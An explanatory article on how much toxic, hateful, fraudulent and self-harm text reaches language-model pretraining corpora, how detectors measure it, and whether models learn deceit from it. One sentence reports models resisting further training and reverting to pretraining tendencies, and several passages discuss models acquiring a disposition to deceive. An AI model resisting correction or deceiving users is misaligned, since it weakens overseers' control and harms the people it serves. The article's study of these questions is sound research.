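# Toxic, manipulative and antisocial text in web training data, and what language models learn from it

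## How web text becomes training data, and why its harmful part matters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, developers train the model to predict text in a corpus, a very large collection of text, most of which usually comes from the public web. Along with encyclopedias, court judgments and recipes, the web contains racial abuse, propaganda, fraud manuals and posts that urge strangers to harm themselves. Researchers study how much of this antisocial text reaches the models and what models learn from it.

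Researchers also study prosocial text, which shows, teaches or defends considerate and honest conduct. The web has plenty of it, and some writers on AI expect models to learn human values from it with little effort. If they are right, models might learn cruelty and deceit from harmful text just as easily.

### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose software follows links across the web and saves copies of the pages. It publishes monthly snapshots, each typically holding terabytes of text. Suppose one saved page teaches readers to run a romance scam by setting up a false dating profile, winning a lonely person's trust over some weeks, then inventing an emergency and asking for money. The saved copy is code written for a browser. An extraction program removes the menus, advertisements and formatting and keeps the running text, which then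 has to pass a series of filters.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters used to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot. The English part of that snapshot held 1.1 billion documents. The filters removed lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, documents with fewer than five sentences, and documents that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. That left 395 million documents. A blocklist filter then removed every document containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive words, leaving 365 million documents, or about 156 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The blocklist removed 8% of those 395 million documents but 21% of their tokens, so the documents it removed were much longer than average.

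The scam page would probably pass all of these filters, because it is written in fluent English and full sentences, and a scam doesn't require obscene words.

Many developers also use trained classifiers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes two main kinds. A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles text that developers already trust, which was Wikipedia, books and an earlier web corpus for OpenAI's GPT-3, and the pages that Wikipedia cites as references for Meta's LLaMA. A toxicity classifier gives each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or abusive. The best-known one, Google's Perspective API, was trained on forum comments that human raters had checked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. That list does not include fraud, so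 a polite guide to deceiving lonely people may well score near zero. Longpre and colleagues warn that they have no ground truth for quality or toxicity, so "toxic" in their experiments means that the classifier rated the text as toxic, whether or not a human reader would agree.

FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, applies similar filters to 96 Common Crawl snapshots and keeps about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as C4. People did much of the filtering for OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. It consists of pages that users of the forum site Reddit linked to and voted up.

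The same text may appear on hundreds of sites, so developers separately search for identical and nearly identical documents and keep one of each. This changes the balance of a corpus as well as its size, because a script that fraudsters have pasted all over the web now counts once.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each source the model will see. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus from 2020, combines 22 sources, including a Common Crawl scrape, books, code, research papers, legal texts and online forums. Its makers chose the sources by hand and left some out as too toxic or explicit. Mixes vary considerably. According to Longpre and colleagues, web pages supplied 82% of the text for both GPT-3 and LLaMA, while forums, social media and other conversation supplied half of the text for Google's PaLM. Researchers who want concentrated toxic text often use 4chan, an anonymous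 message board whose politics section is notorious for racist abuse.

### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining the model reads the corpus token by token and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to make this average as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

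Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, law or kindness, so it scores a sentence from the scam guide in the same way as a sentence from a nursing manual.

A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that it must also keep track of what the people in a text know and want. In a story that one of Anthropic's models helped to write, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he has been seeking for months, and he sends a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model needs some grasp of ambition and bad faith. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a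 model learns to simulate in this way "personas". A model trained on a corpus with enough scam guides will learn the persona of a scammer, among thousands of others.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues a document in keeping with how it begins. It tends to write a plausible second half when given the first half of the scam page, and sympathetic replies when given the opening post in a support forum for fraud victims.

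An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a base model that has gone through post-training. The RLHF Book, a textbook, divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. In preference fine-tuning, it learns to favour the answers people prefer, often using a reward model, a second model trained to predict those preferences. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards correct answers to problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching a base model to play a particular character, the AI Assistant. Post-training is not strictly necessary to produce this character. Marks and colleagues mention an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, and the base model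 continued in the same helpful manner.

### Knowledge, recognition and disposition

A model can learn at least three things from the scam page. The first is knowledge of how such scams work, which is that they begin with flattery, move to a crisis and end with a request for money. The second is recognition, the ability to tell that a new message from a charming stranger who claims to have a customs problem is probably a scam. The third is a disposition, meaning that the model becomes more likely to deceive people itself when it could do otherwise, for instance when a user asks for help with a dating profile and nobody has mentioned fraud.

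A fraud investigator knows thoroughly how fraud works and can recognize it, but should not be inclined to commit it. Experiments can test whether a language model can be like this by measuring its knowledge, recognition and inclinations separately. Longpre and colleagues took this approach with toxic language. To test what their models would write, they used prompts likely to draw out slurs and stereotypes about gender, race and religion, as well as a set of prompts from OpenWebText, and counted the continuations with high toxicity scores. To test recognition, they fine-tuned the same models to label offensive and hateful posts and checked the labels.

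*Social Priors* (2026) reports a case in which models endorsed a view of the world to the same extent but behaved differently. The models were trained on ordinary web text mixed with varying shares of antisocial documents from one of two collections. When either collection supplied 1% of the tokens, the models' endorsement of the documents' view of the world reached 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. In a test of how much money a model would send, however, models trained with one collection sent an average of $4.38, and those trained with the other sent $5.41. When the antisocial documents made up all of the training data, the averages were $3.51 and $4.88. Each condition had only three training runs, but the gap has the same direction at both doses, and a difference in endorsement does not obviously explain it.

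The concept of a disposition is especially hard to apply to base models. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) notes that brains keep expectations and desires separate, whereas a pretrained language model outputs its predictions. In such a model, there is no clear difference between a prediction and a desire. Completing a scam guide therefore shows little more than that a base model can predict scam guides. Evidence of a disposition has to come from prompts that an honest or a dishonest continuation would fit equally well.

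### The argument from abundance and the parity objection

The case for optimism about training data grew out of a dispute over alignment, the fit between an AI system's aims and those of people. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), held that capabilities generalise better than alignment: a system's skills will carry over to new situations and its good behaviour may not. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued for the reverse. One strand of that essay concerns data, and it runs roughly as follows:

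1. A model learns what its training data contain in abundance.
2. The training data contain human moral judgement in abundance.
3. Therefore a model learns human values easily.

Millidge bases the claim about the data on the observation that "humans love to discuss values!" In novels, advice columns, sermons and comment threads, people argue over who behaved badly, and a model that predicts all of this must learn how they tend to judge. It therefore learns values largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. John Wentworth had earlier asked in *Alignment By Default* whether a powerful enough learner would pick up human values without being designed to, and put the chance of aligned AI by that route at about 10%. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had also written in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that language models come "preloaded" with detailed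 knowledge of human preferences and values.

Millidge adds that reward models are often small attachments to a much larger model, yet work well enough, which suggests that judging outcomes is easy compared with achieving them. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can bring it about. But these points all concern judgement, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to get values into an agent so that it acts on them. "Learns human values" in the conclusion can thus mean that the model can tell right from wrong as people do, or that it is inclined to do right. The evidence from abundance bears most directly on the first meaning.

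The parity objection keeps the form of the argument and changes the data:

1. A model learns what its training data contain in abundance.
2. The training data contain cruelty and deceit in abundance.
3. Therefore a model learns cruelty and deceit easily.

The two arguments are compatible if "learns" means learning to recognise. A model that can recognise kindness can presumably recognise a romance scam too, which is no cause for concern. The arguments conflict if "learns" means acquiring a disposition, because the same principle then implies that one corpus produces both an honest model and a dishonest one. The objection shows that the abundance of good text alone cannot establish that models turn out kind, though it does not prove that they turn out cruel. The optimist still has to find a relevant difference between the good text and the bad.

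### Replies that evidence can test

One possible explanation is that harmful text is simply the smaller part. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and it rated documents containing 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. Whether that counts as "abundance" depends on whether the word means a share or an amount, since 5.5% of the sample is 27.6 billion tokens, more than a sixth of the size of C4. The rest is not all prosocial either. Dodge and colleagues found that the website with the most text in C4 is Google's patent archive, which contains little about how to treat people. A fair comparison would be between harmful text and text that teaches decency, and a toxicity classifier can't provide that ratio. Even a small share of harmful text may matter. In *Social Priors*,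 a 1% dose was enough to move the models' beliefs a long way, though a purpose-built collection may push one message more steadily than the scattered harmful text on the web does.

Another reply accepts that there is a lot of harmful text but says it teaches models to recognise harmful behaviour more than it disposes them to engage in it. This is plausible because scam scripts circulate next to warnings, angry replies and court reports, and a model that predicts the whole conversation has to represent the scam as a scam. Byrnes's remark that predicting harmful text and producing it are the same operation in a base model counts against this reply, because any gain in prediction then looks like a gain in production. To settle the matter, experimenters have to add or remove harmful training text and then measure both recognition and behaviour in the same models.

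The remaining reply emphasizes post-training. In the view of Marks and colleagues, a model learns personas of every kind in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Others, such as the scammer, remain in the model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate stages are all public, using 43,960 queries that each force an implicit choice between two values. The base model went along with harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning made it safer, preference fine-tuning then made it less safe again, and the final reinforcement learning changed little. Post-training can evidently change a model's behavior enough to support this reply, though developers do not always control the direction of the change.

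It may also be less independent of the corpus than the reply assumes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama leaned towards "agency", a psychologists' term for competence and getting things done, while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards "communion", or warmth and fellowship. The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which models resisted further training and reverted towards tendencies from pretraining. Minder and colleagues suspect that the Assistant combines fragments of many speakers in the corpus, and that its values come from those fragments.

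## How much toxic and hateful text the corpora contain

Published estimates of the toxic share of C4 range from 0.01% to about 24%. The studies looked for different things, scored long pages differently, chose different cut-offs and did not all use the same version of C4. Most estimates for other corpora of English web text are between 2% and 10% of documents.

### How a detector scores a page

Nobody can read millions of pages, so auditors rely on software. The simplest detector uses a word list and flags any page where the count of listed words reaches a set number. Word lists need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they don't take context into account. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many instances of the word "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, all of which referred to female dogs or other animals.

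Classifiers learn from thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase. To score a new text, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it and converts the total into a score. A neural network can also use word order and context.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored toxicity with Google's Perspective, which was then a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. In Perspective's test data, a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. The developers also calibrated the scores so that about half of the comments that score 0.5 should be toxic. Both properties hold for comments, which are short and have one author. A web page may run to thousands of words and quote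 several people, so a page that scores 0.5 does not necessarily have an even chance of being toxic. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time.

The newest approach is to give a general-purpose language model a definition and ask it to label each page. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote a long prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni that covers five kinds of harm, including hate, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activity. The model labels a page toxic if it promotes or enacts a harm, topical if it reports, studies or warns of one, and safe otherwise. A guide to running romance scams is therefore toxic even if it is politely written.

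To test the prompt, two experts labelled 491 pages, which the researchers had chosen to include many difficult cases. GPT-4 Omni flagged 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic. Perspective flagged 51% of them, even though the researchers cut each page into pieces of 500 characters, used the score of the highest-scoring piece and lowered the cut-off to 0.4. The results varied even more between language models given the same prompt. Google's Gemini 2 Flash flagged 55% of the toxic pages, its smaller Gemma 2 flagged 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 flagged 3%. The comparison is unfair to the other models because the researchers had tuned the wording on GPT-4 Omni, but it shows that a written definition alone does not determine what a model will count as toxic.

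### Pages that Reddit users shared

Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over two corpora of about 8 million documents each: WebText, the GPT-2 corpus, and OpenWebText, an imitation of it. OpenWebText's makers required a Reddit popularity score of at least 3 and kept only English documents longer than 128 tokens. With a cut-off of 0.5, 4.3% of WebText documents and 2.1% of OpenWebText documents counted as toxic.

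This is surprising because OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), yet its corpus had twice the rate. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, so they could differ in many ways unrelated to the exclusions. The ranking also depends on the label. Perspective scores threats, insults, sexual content and other categories separately, and OpenWebText has the higher rate for threats (5.5% against 4.2%) and for attacks on people's identity (5.5% against 5.0%).

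An earlier study of Twitter estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive. Gehman and colleagues concluded that the corpora roughly reflect the "natural" rate of toxicity, though 4.3% is somewhat above that range.

RealToxicityPrompts also found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links posted in subreddits that Reddit later banned or "quarantined", meaning that it restricted access to them. OpenAI did not publish the addresses of WebText's pages, so the researchers could trace only the WebText documents that also appear in OpenWebText. Among these, GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents posted to r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 posted to r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. A document linked from such a forum is not necessarily toxic, since members also link to ordinary news to complain about it, but documents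 from these forums did have higher toxicity scores than the rest.

Using published ratings of news outlets, Gehman and colleagues also found that less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of documents flagged by Perspective (a rank correlation of −0.35). At least 272,000 of the documents common to both corpora, or 12%, came from sites with low or mixed ratings, so a popularity vote on Reddit evidently does not keep such material out.

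### The wider crawl

Reddit users had already selected the pages in these two corpora. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, looked at the crawl itself. They sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's snapshot of November and December 2020, which held 2.6 billion pages, and filtered them by language. That left 5,835,339 pages, which they searched for hate speech with three detectors:

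- HateSonar, a simple classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02%.
- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%.
- A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The three detectors produced similar totals but did not flag the same pages. The word list mostly picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and described violence against particular ethnic groups. The three totals add up to 15.6% of the sample, but the share of pages flagged by at least one detector must be lower, since some pages would have been flagged more than once. A single detector's total is therefore a poor guide to how many hateful pages a careful reader would find.

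Luccioni and Viviano then tested whether a common quality filter would remove this material. It uses a language model trained on Wikipedia to measure each page's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss L that pretraining minimises. Text that resembles Wikipedia has low perplexity, and keyword spam has high perplexity. The researchers ranked the pages by perplexity and split them into three equal groups. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the group least like Wikipedia and only 0.08% of the group most like it. The filter was much less effective against hate speech. The share of pages with three or more hateful terms fell from 8.26% to 6.19% between these groups, and DELIMIT flagged practically the same share of pages in each, at 5.66% and 5.77%.

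A likely reason is that pornographic pages often consist of strings of keywords, whereas people can argue for racial supremacy in well-formed paragraphs. Using a different quality classifier, Longpre and colleagues similarly found that documents in C4 and the Pile with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books account for part of this, because they combine careful prose with swearing and sex.

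Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni label a million English pages each from Common Crawl, which is unfiltered, and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. The model labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, compared with 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual, the kind that C4's blocklist removes most effectively.

These totals measure something different from the 4% to 6% that Luccioni and Viviano reported, although the figures look compatible. Luccioni and Viviano searched only for hate speech. In Mendu and colleagues' sample, only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages were toxic because of hate or violence, and another 1.2% were topical. GPT-4 Omni misses many hateful pages (its sensitivity in that category was 61%), but far too few to explain the difference. Some of the violent pornography that DELIMIT flagged would have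 counted as sexual content under the newer scheme. Much of the rest was probably text that GPT-4 Omni classified as harmless despite its hostile words.

There is little sign that the web became more toxic between 2013 and 2022. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4 from crawls of 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and found that toxicity scores fell slightly in the later versions.

### Long documents and short ones

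Gehman and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of the 8 million documents in OpenWebText were toxic. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) estimated 16.5% for the same corpus, but used a different method. Gehman and colleagues classified each document by a single Perspective score. Elazar and colleagues ran a simpler classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, on every sentence and counted a document as toxic if at least one sentence was flagged.

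Under this rule a document's length matters a great deal. If the classifier flags a share p of sentences, and the sentences are independent of one another, the chance that it flags a document with n sentences is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The median document has 227 tokens in C4 and 634 in OpenWebText, or about 11 and 32 sentences at 20 tokens per sentence. If the classifier flags one sentence in 200 in both corpora, the formula gives 5.4% for C4 and 14.8% for OpenWebText. Elazar and colleagues measured 5.75% and 16.5%. Toxic sentences tend to cluster, so independence is only an approximation, but the calculation suggests that OpenWebText looks about three times as toxic as C4 largely because its documents are longer.

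The same researchers also searched for words from a published list of offensive terms. They applied both methods to ten corpora of English text, captions or code. The last column below shows the sum of their counts of possibly offensive words, divided by the number of tokens.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Median tokens per document | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by word list | Listed words per million tokens |
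|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | pages shared on Reddit | 634 | 16.5% | 13.8% | 477 |
| RedPajama | mixture of sources | 514 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 291 |
| OSCAR | web crawl | 423 | 9.6% | 9.0% | 514 |
| The Pile | mixture of sources | 361 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 312 |
| mC4-en | web crawl | 397 | 6.1% | 0.15% | 14 |
| C4 | web crawl | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 1 |
| S2ORC | academic papers | 4,538 | 10.5% | 16.6% | 136 |
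| peS2o | academic papers | 4,582 | 9.6% | 17.0% | 136 |
| LAION-2B-en | image captions | 10 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 946 |
| The Stack | program code | 430 | 1.2% | 1.85% | 59 |

Academic papers are the most likely documents in the table to contain a listed word, and image captions are among the least likely. Yet listed words are seven times as frequent per token in captions as in papers. The two measures differ because a paper has thousands of tokens in which a listed word could appear, while a caption has about ten. Frequency is arguably the more relevant measure for a language model, because models train on tokens.

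The 0.01% figure for C4 is weak evidence of what the corpus contains, because a blocklist had already filtered it and a second word list was bound to find almost nothing. The classifier still flagged 5.75% of what remained, probably both because the corpus contains abuse without swearwords and because the classifier makes mistakes.

### The cut-off, and why one version of C4 appears 24% toxic

Moving the cut-off changes the result as much as changing the detector does. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.78% of pages contained at least one term from the hate list, 6.38% contained three and 1.16% contained ten. Perspective's documentation suggests any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. When Longpre and colleagues tried several on C4, they lost the following shares of the corpus:

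| Remove documents that score above | Share of C4 removed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.1% |
| 0.7 | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.2% |

The 24.2% is far higher than the 2% to 4% that Gehman and colleagues flagged in similar web pages with the same detector and cut-off. Two features of the experiment explain much of the difference.

Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the blocklist filter, so it still contained the pages most likely to have high scores.

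Their percentages also seem to measure text rather than documents. They do not specify the unit, but they report that the blocklist alone would remove 21.4% of their corpus, which is close to the 21% of tokens it removed from the original C4 and far from the 8% of documents. The choice of unit makes a large difference because highly toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average document. If that ratio applies at a cut-off of 0.5, then 24.2% of the text is about 10% of the documents.

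It is unknown how many of that 10% the blocklist would have caught. About 2% of the documents in standard C4 would score above 0.5 if it would have caught as many as possible, and about 10% if it would have caught none. The lower figure agrees with the 2.1% that Mendu and colleagues found by a completely different method. The way Perspective scored long documents might explain the higher figure. For example, scoring each page by its worst passage would raise the rate. In the Pile, the 0.5 cut-off removed 19.3% of the corpus. Toxic documents there are 3.5 times as long as average, so by the same arithmetic this is between 5% and 6% of documents.

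The 5.5% that Minder and colleagues reported for Dolma 3 in 2026 is also a share of tokens, so it is not directly comparable with Mendu and colleagues' shares of pages.

### Text that reports harm

A newspaper article about a racist attack may quote the attacker's words. A word list will flag both the article and a forum post that celebrates the attack, and a classifier trained on short comments may well do the same. An audit's conclusions can depend on whether it separates toxic pages, like the forum post, from topical pages, like the article. In Mendu and colleagues' sample, topical pages made up 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. Common Crawl had the highest share of toxic pages, but an auditor who counted toxic and topical pages together would conclude that FineWeb was the worst of the three.

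Both filtered corpora contain more news, health and legal writing and fewer shopping pages than the raw crawl, which accounts for much of their text about harmful subjects. Quality filtering can therefore raise the share of pages about harmful subjects without raising the share that promotes harm.

GPT-4 Omni itself has trouble with this distinction. Mendu and colleagues attribute its low accuracy on hate and violence to "reporting" pages, which relay hateful statements without endorsing them. The experts judged that 27% of the pages it labeled toxic in that category were not toxic.

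Fiction poses the same problem. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus, the collection of about 7,000 books that OpenAI trained the first GPT on, and 9.1% were toxic. One of the highest-scoring examples is a line of dialogue in which a character shouts insults at a rival. The rest of the chapter may make plain that the author disapproves of him, but the detector scores only one sentence at a time. So 9.1% is a reasonable estimate of the share of sentences in BookCorpus that are abusive, but a poor estimate of how much of the text encourages abuse.

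### Whose writing detectors get wrong

Some classifier errors mainly affect particular groups. Gehman and colleagues review earlier studies in which classifiers overestimated the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Words like "gay" occur often in abusive comments, so a classifier that relies heavily on individual words will learn to treat them as signs of toxicity.

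In a large corpus, even a slight tendency of this kind produces many false alarms. Elazar and colleagues counted 146 million harmless mentions of minority identities in C4 and 158,000 possibly offensive ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the harmless mentions would raise about 146,000 false alarms, nearly as many as there are possibly offensive mentions.

Toxicity detectors are also known to be less reliable on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Gehman and colleagues split each of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText in half and used a program that estimates from a text's vocabulary how likely it is to be in this variety. Its estimates correlated weakly with Perspective's toxicity scores, at 0.16 for the first halves and 0.21 for the second. These correlations don't show by themselves that Perspective was wrong, because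 the sample was chosen to include many toxic sentences, and those that most resembled African American English might really have been ruder. The evidence for bias comes mainly from earlier studies that examined the labelled data and the detectors directly, and the new result is consistent with them. A developer who deletes everything that scores above a cut-off will probably delete too much text by Black authors.

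Detectors also tend to miss prejudice expressed in polite language because they depend on slurs and swearwords, so their mistakes can lower the measured total as well as inflate it.

Toxicity detectors also make mistakes on older text. Arnett and colleagues work on Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A detector trained on web text gave high scores to passages with words such as "fear" and "army", and to passages with many capital letters, which may just be headlines in an old newspaper.

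They therefore had Meta's Llama 3.1 label 2 million passages in nine languages, including French, German, Polish and Latin. It scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination, with 3 reserved for texts that openly promote hatred or call for violence. Depending on the collection, between 0% and 3% of passages got a 3. The researchers had only about fifteen human-labelled passages to check the model against, and the choice of model affected the scores. Claude 3 Haiku scored more harshly than the human annotators, and GPT-3.5 more mildly. Old printed books also don't show what people post on French or Polish websites today. The large web audits all concern English, so the toxic share of web text in other languages is still largely unmeasured.

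### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Suppose that a detector flags a share q of all pages. To get from q to the true share of toxic pages, π, one needs the detector's sensitivity s and also its specificity c, the share of harmless pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages consist of the toxic pages that it catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

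Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Mendu and colleagues' detector flags q = 4.1% of Common Crawl and has a sensitivity of s = 0.79. They do not report its specificity. If the specificity is 99%, the true share is 0.031 / 0.78, or about 4.0%, close to the observed share. If it is 97%, the true share is 0.011 / 0.76, or about 1.4%, nearly two thirds lower than at 99%.

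In the second case, about 14,500 of every million pages are toxic, and the detector catches 11,400 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 985,500 harmless pages, or 29,600. In total it flags 41,000 pages, which matches the observed rate, and more than two thirds of them are harmless. When toxic pages are rare, even a small error rate on harmless pages can produce more false alarms than there are toxic pages.

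For the same reason, the precision that Mendu and colleagues report does not settle the matter. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are toxic, and it was 87% on the 491 expert-labelled pages. But about a third of those pages were toxic, so there were comparatively few harmless ones to flag by mistake. The published figures imply that GPT-4 Omni wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless pages in that set, a specificity of about 94%. Its error rate must be lower on ordinary Common Crawl pages, because it flagged only 4.1% of all pages there.

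The result for C4 narrows the range further. GPT-4 Omni flagged 2.1% of C4's pages, so its specificity there must be at least 97.9%. If it does equally well on Common Crawl, the true toxic share of Common Crawl lies between 2.6% and 5.2%, where the upper figure assumes no false alarms. It may do at least as well, since its typical mistake is to flag pages that report on harm, and C4 has twice as many of those. The least reliable figure in this calculation is the sensitivity, which comes from a small set of hand-picked pages. If GPT-4 Omni misses more than 21% of the toxic pages in an ordinary sample, the true share is higher.

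### From a share to a number of pages

If 2.1% of C4's 365 million documents are toxic, the corpus contains about 7.7 million toxic documents. Correcting for a specificity of 99% lowers the share to 1.4%, or about 5 million documents.

If toxic pages in FineWeb are of average length, a 3.9% share amounts to 585 billion tokens, nearly four times the size of C4. A model trained on all of FineWeb also trains on roughly 25 times as much non-toxic text.

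## Fraud guides, propaganda and manipulation, and the text that warns against them

Audits of hate and abuse reveal little about deceit, because someone who wants to deceive a stranger usually has to be pleasant. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (2024) defines a scam as an attempt to defraud a person or group after first gaining their trust. Toxicity detectors rely on rude wording, which would prevent a scammer from gaining that trust.

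### One scam under two definitions

Here are three invented passages about the same romance scam.

| Passage | Is it rude, disrespectful or abusive? | Does it promote or enact an illegal harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A guide for scammers: "Write to her every morning and ask about her late husband. In week five, tell her that customs is holding your tools." | No | Yes |
| A victim's post: "You lying piece of scum, I hope you rot in prison." | Yes | No |
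| A bank's advice page: "Be careful if someone you have never met asks you to pay a customs fee." | No | No |

The middle column applies Perspective's definition of toxicity. The last column applies the definition of illegal harm that Mendu and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 Omni, which covers detailed guides to financial fraud, promotion of darknet markets and ways to expose people's private details. Under their scheme, the bank's page would count as topical because it raises awareness of a crime. A filter that relied only on toxicity scores would delete the victim's post and keep the guide.

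### Pages that promote fraud, propaganda and self-harm

GPT-4 Omni labeled a million pages from each corpus. Each cell below gives the share of toxic pages, then the share of topical pages.

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
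| All five categories | 4.1% / 3.4% | 2.1% / 6.8% | 3.9% / 10.6% |

The table omits two categories, sexual content and hate/violence, which abuse detectors cover best. A page can have labels in several categories. Illegal, ideological and self-inflicted harm account for 44% of the toxic labels in Common Crawl, 67% in C4 and 72% in FineWeb. So most of the toxic text remaining in the filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, is of kinds that abuse detectors do not target.

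Fraud guides are only part of the illegal category. Mendu and colleagues report that 47% of the toxic pages in that category concern smuggling and 33% concern hacking. If those groups do not overlap, fraud and all other crimes make up the remaining 20%, or between 0.14% and 0.18% of all pages. In C4 that would be about half a million pages. The number of fraud guides could be higher, since some hacking pages presumably teach phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or other trusted organization to get passwords or money.

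Ideological harm, which includes health disinformation, political radicalisation and pseudoscience, is the category closest to propaganda. GPT-4 Omni did worst here, with a sensitivity of 0.57 on the 50 pages that experts had placed in the category. If it misses the same share in an ordinary sample, the true figure could be as high as 0.4% to 1.1%, compared with the measured 0.2% to 0.6%, though correcting for false alarms would lower that estimate. Pseudoscience is easy to miss because it often imitates the tone of a report. For example, GPT-4 Omni labelled as topical a passage that says, without any caution, that a Dr Hans Hertel found that microwaves cause DNA changes that can lead to cancer.

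Of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, 91% concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, including one on how to vomit quickly and quietly. The shares for this category are the least certain of the three. The experts' set contained only 12 such pages, and GPT-4 Omni found 10 of them. With so small a sample, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The experts also disagreed with 41% of the toxic labels it gave in this category.

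### Why filtered corpora contain more discussion per harmful page

Common Crawl has about 0.8 topical pages for every toxic one, compared with 3.2 in C4 and 2.7 in FineWeb. Deleting harmless pages would not change this ratio, so the filters behind C4 and FineWeb must remove a larger share of toxic pages than of topical ones.

Pornography explains some of this difference, since toxic sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. Without the sexual category, the ratio is about 1.4 in Common Crawl, 3.3 in C4 and 2.7 in FineWeb, so a large difference remains. The filters favour fluent prose, which leaves a larger share of news, health and legal writing in the filtered corpora, and this probably accounts for the remaining difference.

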